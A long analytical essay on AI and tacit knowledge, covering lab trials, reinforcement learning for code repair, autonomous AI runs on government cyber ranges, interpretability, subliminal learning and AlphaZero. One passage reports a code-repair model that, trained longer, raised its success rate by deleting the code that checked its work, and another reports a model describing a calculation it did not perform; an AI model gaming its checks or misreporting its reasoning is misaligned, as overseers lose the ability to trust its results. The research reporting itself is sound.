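As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of novices doing lab work with 2026 models, though Active Site intends to repeat its study. The forecasters' first predictions were far too high. After seeing the 2025 result, they expected only 7% of novices with models to finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have corrected too much, especially if wrong advice was a major reason novices did poorly in 2025.

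Bench trials struggle to keep up with new models. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the Active Site trial's senior authors counted four leading models released while the study was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major benchmark, and four people worked on it for more than a year. He thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money and proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark results mean. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest turning the difficulties people meet in a large trial into tests for later models, so that each trial stays useful for longer.

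Trials of experts at the bench are missing too. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than students, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that dual-use work of this kind needs closer oversight. Yet the differences between experts and novices could matter a great deal. Experts already have the hand skills, can describe a problem precisely, and are more likely to notice bad advice, so a model's answer might be the only thing they lack.

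The available evidence on trained people is indirect. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe a system called CRISPR-GPT, with which junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments. This shows that people can work with such a system, but measuring how much it helped them would require a comparison group. In another study that Chan and colleagues cite, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly in three experiments. The robot did the delicate handling, so the result does not show how well an AI can teach a person to do it.

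## How AI systems learn skills by practice

The language models in these trials could often suggest why an experiment had failed, although no programmer had written them rules for doing so. MYCIN's builders had to get each rule from a specialist, but developers now mostly train a model on records of skilled work or let it practise, and often do both. Both methods change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, without anyone having to put the skill into words.

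### Learning from records

In imitation learning, a model sees the situation a skilled worker faced and predicts what the worker did next. Its penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose that when a program suddenly stops working, experienced programmers begin by checking for a new version of some component eight times out of ten. If the model expects this check with probability p, its average penalty is

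−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = 0.8. Training that reduces the penalty therefore gives the model the programmers' habit, even if none of them ever mentioned it. Goldberg did something similar when he fitted equations to clinicians' judgements, but his equations used only 11 test scores, while a language model has billions of weights and can take in a whole error message.

An AI system can learn a habit by imitation only if the habit leaves some trace in the record. A file of finished program changes omits the ideas the programmers tried and dropped, and laboratory notebooks seldom record how quickly someone moved her hand. A system that learns by imitation also copies mistakes, so developers often keep only the successful attempts.

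Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues used this method at LinkedIn (*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, 2025). They trained a small model on 311 records of successful program repairs, made partly by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they estimate is 56 times larger. The small model repaired 12.3% of the test problems, compared with 15.1% for GPT-4.1. That difference could easily be due to chance, but nine days of live use showed a similar gap, so the small model was probably slightly worse than GPT-4.1.

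### One cycle of practice

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. This is learning by doing, as in Wright's aircraft factories, but much faster. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), reinforcement learning suits complex software tasks because it is hard to define the correct steps but easy to measure whether the finished program works.

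Zhu and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning to real repair problems from LinkedIn. Each involved a program that would not build, meaning that the computer could not turn its source code into working software that passed the required checks. A training cycle went roughly as follows:

1. The model receives the program, an error message and a suggested fix based on past repairs.
2. It reads files, changes the code and tries to build the program, within a limit of 30 steps.
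3. The attempt scores 1 if the build succeeds and 0 if it does not.
4. The model makes four separate attempts at the same problem, and the training software compares each score with the average of the four.
5. The software adjusts the weights so that the choices made in the better attempts become more likely and those made in the worse ones less likely.

In the usual form of this method, the size of the adjustment depends on

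(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. These scores do not identify which of the 30 steps made the difference. But over thousands of attempts, a useful step appears more often in the successes than in the failures, so training makes it more likely.

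If all four attempts fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. A set of four is useful only if it contains both a success and a failure. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting both is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. That is 88% for a model that succeeds half the time, 25% for one that succeeds 7% of the time, and 4% for one that succeeds 1% of the time.

Developers often train a model by imitation first, so that it sometimes succeeds when it starts to practise. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system that learned from a stronger model's demonstrations before practising. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a similar two-stage method raised a model's success rate on a standard set of software problems from 11% to 39%.

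After 1,000 rounds of practice, the LinkedIn model's success rate rose from 7% to 27% on one set of new problems and from 17% to 24% on another. Before training, it followed a set routine of searching, reading and rewriting files. Afterwards, it mostly updated outdated components and rebuilt the program. It had also learned to retry failed builds, because builds sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code.

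Zhu and colleagues compare the trained model to an experienced engineer. The comparison seems generous, because about 80% of the errors in their data involved such components, and the model had learned what usually worked on them. It did only slightly better than before training in LinkedIn's full repair system, which differed somewhat from the simplified one used for practice. When the researchers trained it for three times as long, its success rate rose to 65%, but it achieved this by deleting the code that checked its work.

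### What practice requires

Practice of this kind works when attempts take few resources, results come quickly and success can be checked reliably. Kahneman and Klein named similar conditions for human intuition, but a model needs far more attempts than a person. Training for 1,000 rounds, with eight problems per round and four attempts at each, takes 32,000 attempts. To get through them, Zhu and colleagues ran up to 32 builds at once and left out any problem whose first build took 100 seconds or more. In the full system, builds averaged three minutes and occasionally took more than an hour.

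Even in software, the check can be unreliable. When Zhu and colleagues went back to repairs that had once worked, 40% no longer built, partly because the components they relied on had changed. The researchers had to keep the versions of those components constant before they could trust the scores. *ExecCritic* describes training a model to write better checks by rewarding tests that accept correct repairs and reject wrong ones. If a technical fault spoils an attempt, the system excludes it instead of counting it as a failure.

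A model can practise breaking into computers under similar conditions if the computers are simulated. Engineers can copy a simulated network, reset it after each attempt and check automatically whether the model reached its goal. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then change the network or shut the attacker out.

### Cyber forces and simulated networks

States have found it difficult to build cyber forces with human staff. By 2022 more than 40 had publicly set up a military cyber command, but Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, argued that few people appreciated how much time and money an effective one takes. He listed five requirements: people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation. People mattered most. Besides technical specialists, a command needs linguists,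 lawyers, strategists and analysts who understand the target country and organisation. Without them, it might wipe an oil company's server flawlessly but fail to change the target government's policy.

Smeets thought commentators paid too much attention to secret software flaws, since known ones can be just as effective for an attacker who understands the target well. Nakayama (2023), in *No shortcuts*, summarises Smeets's book as saying that only a few states, such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively carry out cyber operations.

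This agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that biological weapons programmes could recruit experts and still fail to use them well. But the small number of active states is weak evidence of how hard the work is, because a government may hide its operations or have no reason to conduct them. Smeets was also describing what a military command needs, and a criminal gang doesn't need all of it, such as lawyers or a foreign policy.

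Smeets thinks a command needs, among other things, a cyber range, which is a simulated network where staff can train and test their tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, uses such ranges to see how far a model can get without human help. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

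In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower. A month later, a newer version of the model had finished it, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table lists that version's results alongside those from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with AISI's American counterpart, and from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The exact counts for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

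| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
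| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time, so it is evidently reliable on this range.

A range leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, the models start with access to the network, and the designers built in a route to the goal. Zero Energy has stronger protection and no planted route, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several things the range lacks, including a security team, real users and the cloud services most organisations rely on. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test.

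Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not provide "evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

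An active defender can greatly hinder an attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which one AI system attacked a simulated network while another defended it. In one scenario, the attacker failed to take over any of the 15 computers. In another, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of computers it took over by 45%. AISI's completion rates would probably be lower on a network with an active defender, though these two scenarios don't show how much lower.

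The results weaken the part of Smeets's argument that concerns technical staff. In a human team, analysts, developers, operators and testers have to learn to work with one another, which takes what Sims called transactional knowledge. A single model that goes through a whole range alone needs much less of it. Its skill is also easier to copy than a person's, because anyone who has the model's weights can run a second copy, while a state that wants another good operator has to recruit and train one.

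The developer of Kimi K3 planned to let anyone download the model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the leading downloadable models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Smeets's argument still applies to the work that the ranges leave out, such as choosing a target, understanding the people who use its network and deciding what an attack is meant to achieve. AISI did not test any of this, nor did it measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Because developers publish little about how they train their leading models, outsiders cannot tell how much of the models' skill came from imitation and how much from practice.

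### Practice in a laboratory

Laboratory biology is much less suited to learning by practice. Attempts use up materials and staff time, cells need time to grow, and the same procedure can give different results on different days. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work.

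Success is also harder to define. In Briefly's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks show how AI can accelerate scientific discovery*, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, calls designing the best experiment a "hard-hard problem" because finding an answer and checking it are both difficult.

*Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a study in which OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve a standard cloning method, using a harmless gene that makes bacteria glow green. The task was unusually suitable because each round took only a day or two and the researchers could measure success by counting bacterial colonies. GPT-5 proposed the changes, and human scientists did all the bench work in the main experiments and uploaded the results without advising the model. The final method produced 79 times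 as many correct clones as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

Most of that gain came without practice. GPT-5 worked on joining the pieces of DNA over five rounds, seeing the best earlier results each time, and this made the method 2.6 times as efficient. A change to the next step, in which bacteria take up the DNA, made it 36 times as efficient. GPT-5 proposed that change in a single round of 13 ideas, without any results to learn from. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can suggest good ideas from what it already knows than that it can learn a laboratory skill by trial and error.

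Random variation also distorted the search, because the scientists tested each of 44 versions of the joining step only once. If the random error in a measurement had a standard deviation of 30%, the best version would have looked about 65% better than average even if none of the 44 made any difference. When the scientists retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects than before. OpenAI thinks that an occasional lucky result led to a whole family of similar ideas being included in later rounds. Repeating every test would have reduced the problem but required much more work.

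The number of attempts is the other obstacle. At ten reactions a round, the 32,000 attempts that the LinkedIn model made would take about nine to 18 years. GPT-5 needed so few attempts because it started with a great deal of knowledge about biology, and because the researchers put the results into its next prompt instead of retraining it on them. OpenAI says that the gains are specific to its set-up, and that it does not expect the new way of joining DNA to replace the simpler standard method for most purposes.

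An automated laboratory can run far more reactions at once. In a separate project, GPT-5 designed experiments aimed at making a protein more efficiently outside living cells, and robotic equipment at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. People still had to handle the chemical ingredients and oversee changes to the procedure, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* explains.

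All the improvements involved one protein. When the researchers tried 12 others, a common laboratory test detected only six of them. Once, a unit-conversion error in the code caused a plate to be filled with only two kinds of sugar, so it produced no protein. A technician preparing that plate by hand might well have noticed the mistake.

### Robot hands

Red Queen Bio also worked with the company Robot on Rails to build a robot that could carry out a cloning procedure written in ordinary English. A language model translated the instructions into actions, a camera system found the equipment, and other software planned the robot's movements. The robot moved tubes, mixed liquids, heated cells and spread them on plates, tasks that a novice has to practise.

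OpenAI compared the robot's work with that of human scientists. With one of GPT-5's early improvements, the scientists got 2.39 times as many colonies as with the standard method, and the robot got 2.13 times as many. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did. A robot that is equally rough with every sample can still show which of two methods is better, because the roughness affects both. It is a poor substitute for a skilled person when the work needs a high yield.

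OpenAI suggests that the robot measured liquids less precisely, controlled temperature less well and missed some of the nuances of how people handle cells. The first two are problems of engineering and calibration. The third is a matter of somatic tacit knowledge, which the robot's makers would have to identify or let the robot discover by practice. Each attempt would use up cells and materials, and the robot could learn from it only after the colonies had grown.

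On this evidence, robots can carry out a whole laboratory step from written instructions, but not yet as deftly as a practised scientist. The test dates from December 2025 and involved one robot, which its makers had tuned for this kind of procedure. Newer robots may be more dexterous, but a robot could do worse on an unfamiliar task.

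## Knowledge that AI systems use but cannot state

Opaque knowledge is knowledge that an AI system demonstrably uses but that people cannot yet extract in a form they can check. For example, the LinkedIn model learned through practice to retry failed builds. Its developers could see this habit in its behavior, but they could not have found it by reading the model's weights.

An AI system's knowledge can be opaque because the system cannot report what it uses, or because people cannot find it in the weights. Either problem can occur alone. A model might describe its method correctly even though nobody can verify the description, or researchers might uncover a method that the model describes wrongly. Anthropic's researchers found an example of the latter when they studied how a language model adds.

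### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, learned from text and had no built-in calculator, yet it could add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one path through the network made a rough estimate of the total while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the network combined the two to get 95. According to the paper, the model had not memorised a table of sums, nor was it using the method taught in schools.

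Suppose the rough path narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97. The last digits, 6 and 9, add up to 15, so the answer must end in 5. Only one number in any run of ten does, so the network can reach 95 without having to carry.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do them without such a guide. Nothing in its training forced the explanation to match the calculation. Cyclists make a similar mistake when they believe they start a turn by pointing the handlebar where they want to go.

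*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full technical account of this work. The researchers also changed steps inside the model to see whether its answer changed. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas. They replaced it with the one for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is much better evidence of how the model reached its answer than anything it could have written about itself.

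Some of the model's explanations were accurate. For the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched the steps the researchers found inside it. But for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. A user who sees only the written explanations cannot tell which are accurate.

Even on short prompts, the researchers' tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what they showed may have been an artefact of the tools. A person needed several hours to understand what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours for 50 words, a 5,000-word prompt would take 300 hours, even if the difficulty grew only in proportion to the length.

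### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's internal state that the model can talk about. A language model processing text keeps a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and each layer of the network updates that list. The list at the final layer determines what the model writes next.

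Call the list at some middle layer h and the list at the final layer f. A small change in h changes f, both at the same place in the text and at later places. The researchers measured these effects and averaged them over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂f/∂h

Multiplying an internal state h by J and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging across many texts helps distinguish a representation that consistently disposes the model to produce a word from one that may lead to that word by accident in a single text.

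In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. It counted to five, and the ranked words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the answer. In other tests, the ranked words identified a bug in code the model was reading, or the biological function of a protein given only as a raw sequence.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that the model it studied can report and reason with a small set of its representations, but cannot report a much larger volume of its processing. When the researchers suppressed the small set, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. The paper compares the larger volume of processing to the brain activity that controls breathing and posture. It takes no position on whether the model experiences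 anything.

The result recalls Polanyi's batsman, who can describe the ball he is watching but not how he uses his feel for the bat. Even the reportable part contains less than a learner would want, because the word for a protein's function is a conclusion and does not show which features of the sequence led the model to it.

The method also misses concepts because, in its basic form, it finds only those that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. A concept's absence from the ranked words is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot report it.

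### Skill in a file

An AI system with opaque knowledge resembles a skilled person who cannot explain her skill, but its skill is easy to transfer because anyone who has the weights can copy them. The Glasgow physicists needed a Russian colleague beside them to measure sapphire properly because this kind of skill is hard to pass from person to person.

Knowledge in a model's weights does not fit easily into the usual definitions of tacit and explicit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi define knowledge as explicit if people can pass it on in a computer file, which makes everything in the weights explicit, even what nobody can state. Among people, knowledge that could not be stated usually could not be sent either, so the definition did not have to specify which of the two limits made it tacit.

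A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. On suitable computers, the copy can do everything the original can. By comparison, the virologists at the Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons work. Unlike Lockheed's factory, a stored model doesn't lose its skill through disuse, although the skill can become outdated when the software or equipment around it changes.

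Scarce expertise is a safeguard partly because a new group has to find an expert, persuade her to help and wait while she trains others. She may refuse or report the request, and governments may notice if she moves abroad. A group that copies a model avoids all of this for any work the model can do alone, and it can run as many copies at once as it has computers for.

Whoever controls a model's weights and the computers that run it has much of the control that experts used to have. A company that runs a model on its own machines can refuse requests and look for signs of misuse, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders. It loses that control over any copy that someone steals or that it publishes, and it cannot recall those copies. A single leak can supply any number of users. If five organisations hold a secret model and each has an independent 5% chance of losing it in a given year,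 the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Copying a model spreads only the skills it has. Most novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had trouble with cloning and growing a virus whether or not they had language models, so a copied model would not have replaced a trained technician. On AISI's simulated networks, however, the models did the whole task themselves. A shortage of experts therefore still gives some protection in laboratory work, but much less in the parts of a cyber operation that a model can already carry out.

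Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less likely to catch one another's errors than the same number of experts who trained in different places. If a model recommends the wrong piece of DNA, a second copy may give the same answer and create false confidence in it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also acquire something from one another without anyone copying the weights. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

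1. Researchers instruct one model, the "teacher", to favour a particular animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

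The student sometimes names cats far more often than before, although a person who read every list would find no mention of them. Similarly, in Collins's account of laboratory visits, a visitor could pick up a habit that neither he nor his host had noticed.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and questioned. In one set of tests, they used the same opening instruction for both training and questioning. At the best setting, 50.4% of replies mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. When they removed the instruction during questioning, only 12.9% did. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

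Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that conclusion because they produced the effect without LoRA in a small model with 160 million weights. They also found that traits can pass between different models, though much more weakly. When teacher and student began as the same model, the student became more likely to name the chosen animal than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers in 97% of runs. This fell to 19% when teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. In the successful runs, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points for identical models and 0.8 for different ones.

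Part of the hidden signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. These kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in the small models, but only 5% to 36% in a larger family of models. Anyone could count the frequencies, but could not learn from them alone that the teacher favoured elephants.

People who check training data by reading it may therefore miss something a model will learn from it. But in these experiments, models passed on simple preferences, and the effect was strong only between nearly identical models. The results do not show that models can pass on a complicated skill, such as repairing software or planning an experiment, through lists of numbers.

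### New chess concepts for grandmasters

People can sometimes learn from a model even though nobody can state the knowledge it uses. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the numbers inside the program's network, although it was not trained on any human games.

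Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. They treated a concept as a direction, v, among the numbers that make up the network's internal state. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores several possible continuations and chooses one. If a concept explains the choice, the states along the chosen line (z⁺) should usually contain more of it than those along a rejected line (z⁻):

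v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Each pair of states gives one such inequality, which is reversed if AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something. A computer then finds the simplest v that satisfies them all, meaning the one whose entries have the smallest total size.

This produced many candidate concepts, some of which were familiar or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers looked for a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of a concept's example positions. They trained that version on some of the positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games did not represent those concepts better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

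Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for those puzzles before attempting new puzzles based on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
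|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last score may really be 7 of 16, since *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives it as 44%. Either way, the group went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

In one example, most players would use a rook to attack the opponent's weakened king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back and regrouped on the other side of the board, a slow plan that was the only way to keep its advantage. In another, it provoked a small pawn move that let it sacrifice its queen several moves later. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of the four puzzles based on it beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

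The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for that mix of gains and losses. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck, but it is less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from the grandmasters realising that the puzzles rewarded strange-looking moves. They did run a control when teaching the concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept. Having four more grandmasters study random positions would have made the human result easier to interpret.

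Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, nobody had put them into words. The grandmasters saw no names or descriptions, and Schut and colleagues say their own descriptions may not capture the full depth of the ideas. The players learned as apprentices do, by studying a master's choices and trying to make similar ones. They were among the best players in the world, so the study does not show that an ordinary player could learn the concepts.

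Earlier versions of AlphaZero learned a concept from the finished version in 50 passes through a small set of examples. Reaching the same level through self-play would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training. Knowledge that took a machine a long time to discover can therefore pass quickly to a related machine, but even the best human learners acquire only part of it.

### Reading scientific models

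Scientists hope to learn from models of living things in a similar way. They train a model to predict something, such as a disease from a medical scan, and then investigate what the model relies on. Anthropic says such methods are already used in medical imaging and genomics, where examining a model can reveal new scientific knowledge.

A pattern found in a scientific model is a hypothesis that still needs checking. A chess player can test an idea by playing it out, but a model that detects disease in scans may be responding to a real sign of illness or to a mark left by one hospital's scanner. Somebody usually has to test the pattern with new patients or in a laboratory. The pattern may save a scientist years of looking in the wrong place, but people who can do the experiment are still needed.

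### Putting experts' habits into words

Language models can also help people describe what human experts do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations between primary school pupils and mathematics tutors. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, followed by one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. They asked the model to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

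The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and asked each of them to reply to five pupils' mistakes. One group received the model's guidance, and two others received different versions of it. A fourth group received a three-step framework that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors, and a fifth received no guidance. The final sample was 456 people.

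GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful to the pupil and how caring they were. Without guidance, the novices averaged 0.84 points below the experts. With the framework from the interviews, they averaged 0.43 points below. With the model's guidance from the conversations, they averaged 0.09 points above, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The records of what experts did were essential. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations helped novices no more than the interview framework did. In a similar process, Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, wrote both the guidance and the replies. Its guidance did not improve its replies, even when the guidance came from the conversations.

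This comparison does not fully support the paper's title. Replies written with the model's guidance were more caring than those written with the interview framework, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's guidance was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, whereas the framework listed encouragement as one option among many. Novices could easily follow the model's instruction, and about 60% of their replies began with something like "Great job". An expert who left this out of an interview may have thought it too obvious to mention.

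A further test supports that reading. The researchers had GPT-4o itself write replies to the pupils, using general advice from a college's web page on correcting students positively. These replies scored about as well overall as those based on the guidance from the conversations, and somewhat better for caring. But they were less useful, so the conversations did contain something specific to teaching mathematics. In Collins's terms, most of what the model extracted was probably relational tacit knowledge, which the experts could have written down.

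The scoring is another weakness. Eight people with tutoring experience agreed fairly well with GPT-4o about which replies were caring, but less well about which were useful. Nobody measured whether the pupils would have learned more from the replies.

Still, the method could make tacit knowledge much easier to collect. The researchers who studied the neonatal nurses had to interview them incident by incident, but a model can look for patterns in hundreds of recorded cases at once. The method works best when the record contains nearly everything the expert did, as a written tutoring conversation does. A laboratory notebook contains much less, so a model could more easily work out why a scientist changed a procedure than how she handles a pipette.

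### Can a machine learn from a society it does not live in?

Collins doubts that machines can have collective tacit knowledge, because they do not take part in a society. A new member of a laboratory learns what counts as a clean result partly because her colleagues reject some of hers. When the field changes its standards, hers change too. A language model learns from records of such exchanges, and its weights stay the same until somebody trains it again.

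Language models, however, write fluent English. If writing good English requires collective knowledge, as Collins thought, then the models either have that knowledge or have something that serves the same function.

A defender of Collins can answer that the models borrow this knowledge from people. Members of a society wrote the text the models learned from, and others judged the models' replies during later training. This is true, but where the knowledge came from doesn't settle whether the models have it. Someone who left England 30 years ago still speaks English, even though she learned it from other people and her English may be slightly dated.

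The objection is stronger for knowledge that a small group shares and seldom records. The AI agents that Reilly and colleagues tested, for example, rarely chose the same next experiment as the laboratory. They may have lacked the judgement that scientists absorb from one another, or they may just have had too little practice at such decisions. Developers could investigate this by putting a model and a human newcomer into a working laboratory and comparing how quickly each learns its unwritten customs.

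People also disagree about whether "knowledge" is the right word for what a model has. Many philosophers hold that knowing a fact requires believing it with good reason, and it is unclear whether a model believes anything. Ryle's idea of "knowing how" fits more easily because it concerns what someone can do. Schut and colleagues avoid the question of belief by counting a concept as knowledge if passing it from one agent to another helps the second agent solve a task.

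Gourlay's objection to Polanyi's account of cycling also applies here, since researchers might find a chess concept in a network that does not use it. But they can test a network in a way they cannot test a cyclist. When Schut and colleagues shifted AlphaZero's internal state slightly towards a known concept, it solved more puzzles that depended on that concept, so it was evidently using the concept.

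The word "knowledge" may still mislead people by suggesting that what the model has learned is true. A model can rely on a coincidence in its training data and perform well until the coincidence no longer holds. People usually ask an expert for her reasons to catch such errors. With opaque knowledge, they have to test the model instead on new cases that differ enough from its training data for the coincidence to fail.

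## How to count expertise in a threat assessment

An intelligence analyst cannot test a foreign laboratory's staff, so she has to use what she may know about its purchases and publications to judge whether they could make a weapon, and how soon. Her answer may be "soon" or "probably never", depending on how much skill she thinks they lack.

### Two models of analysis

In September 2012, American and British scientists and social scientists met intelligence officers in London to discuss threats from new biotechnology. Vogel helped arrange the meeting and described two competing models from it in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Gerald Epstein of the US Department of Homeland Security presented the "biotech revolution" model. An analyst who uses it counts published science, materials, equipment and money, and looks at how widely they have spread. All of these are becoming easier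 to get, so she expects the threat to grow quickly.

The sociologist Paul Martin presented the alternative, which Vogel calls the "biotech evolution" model. An analyst using this model usually expects slower progress. She asks who has done this kind of work before, who trained them, and how well the different specialists work together. She also asks whether equipment that works in a university would work at the group's own site, which might be an outpost in Afghanistan.

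The second model can make a threat look larger or smaller. If a state institute buys modern equipment and hires 12 biologists with doctorates, it looks the same under the first model as any other institute with that equipment and staff. Under the second model, it looks much weaker if the 12 are strangers with no experience of the task, and much stronger if they all came from the same successful laboratory.

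Counting equipment and trained people also produces lists of suspects so long that they give an agency little idea where to look. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) cites a 1993 estimate by a congressional research office that more than 100 states could develop biological weapons. About a decade later, the State Department named eight that it thought were violating the treaty banning these weapons. Most of the others probably didn't want such weapons, so the difference doesn't show that they lacked the skill to make them.

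Vogel thought American agencies had mostly followed the first model and recruited accordingly. In 2006 they set up a group of outside experts in biology, but she found no sign that it included historians or social scientists. She proposed mixed teams whose members would share responsibility for their conclusions, and a "red team" of outsiders to challenge technical assumptions by studying particular people and places. She also wanted analysts to study why projects fail.

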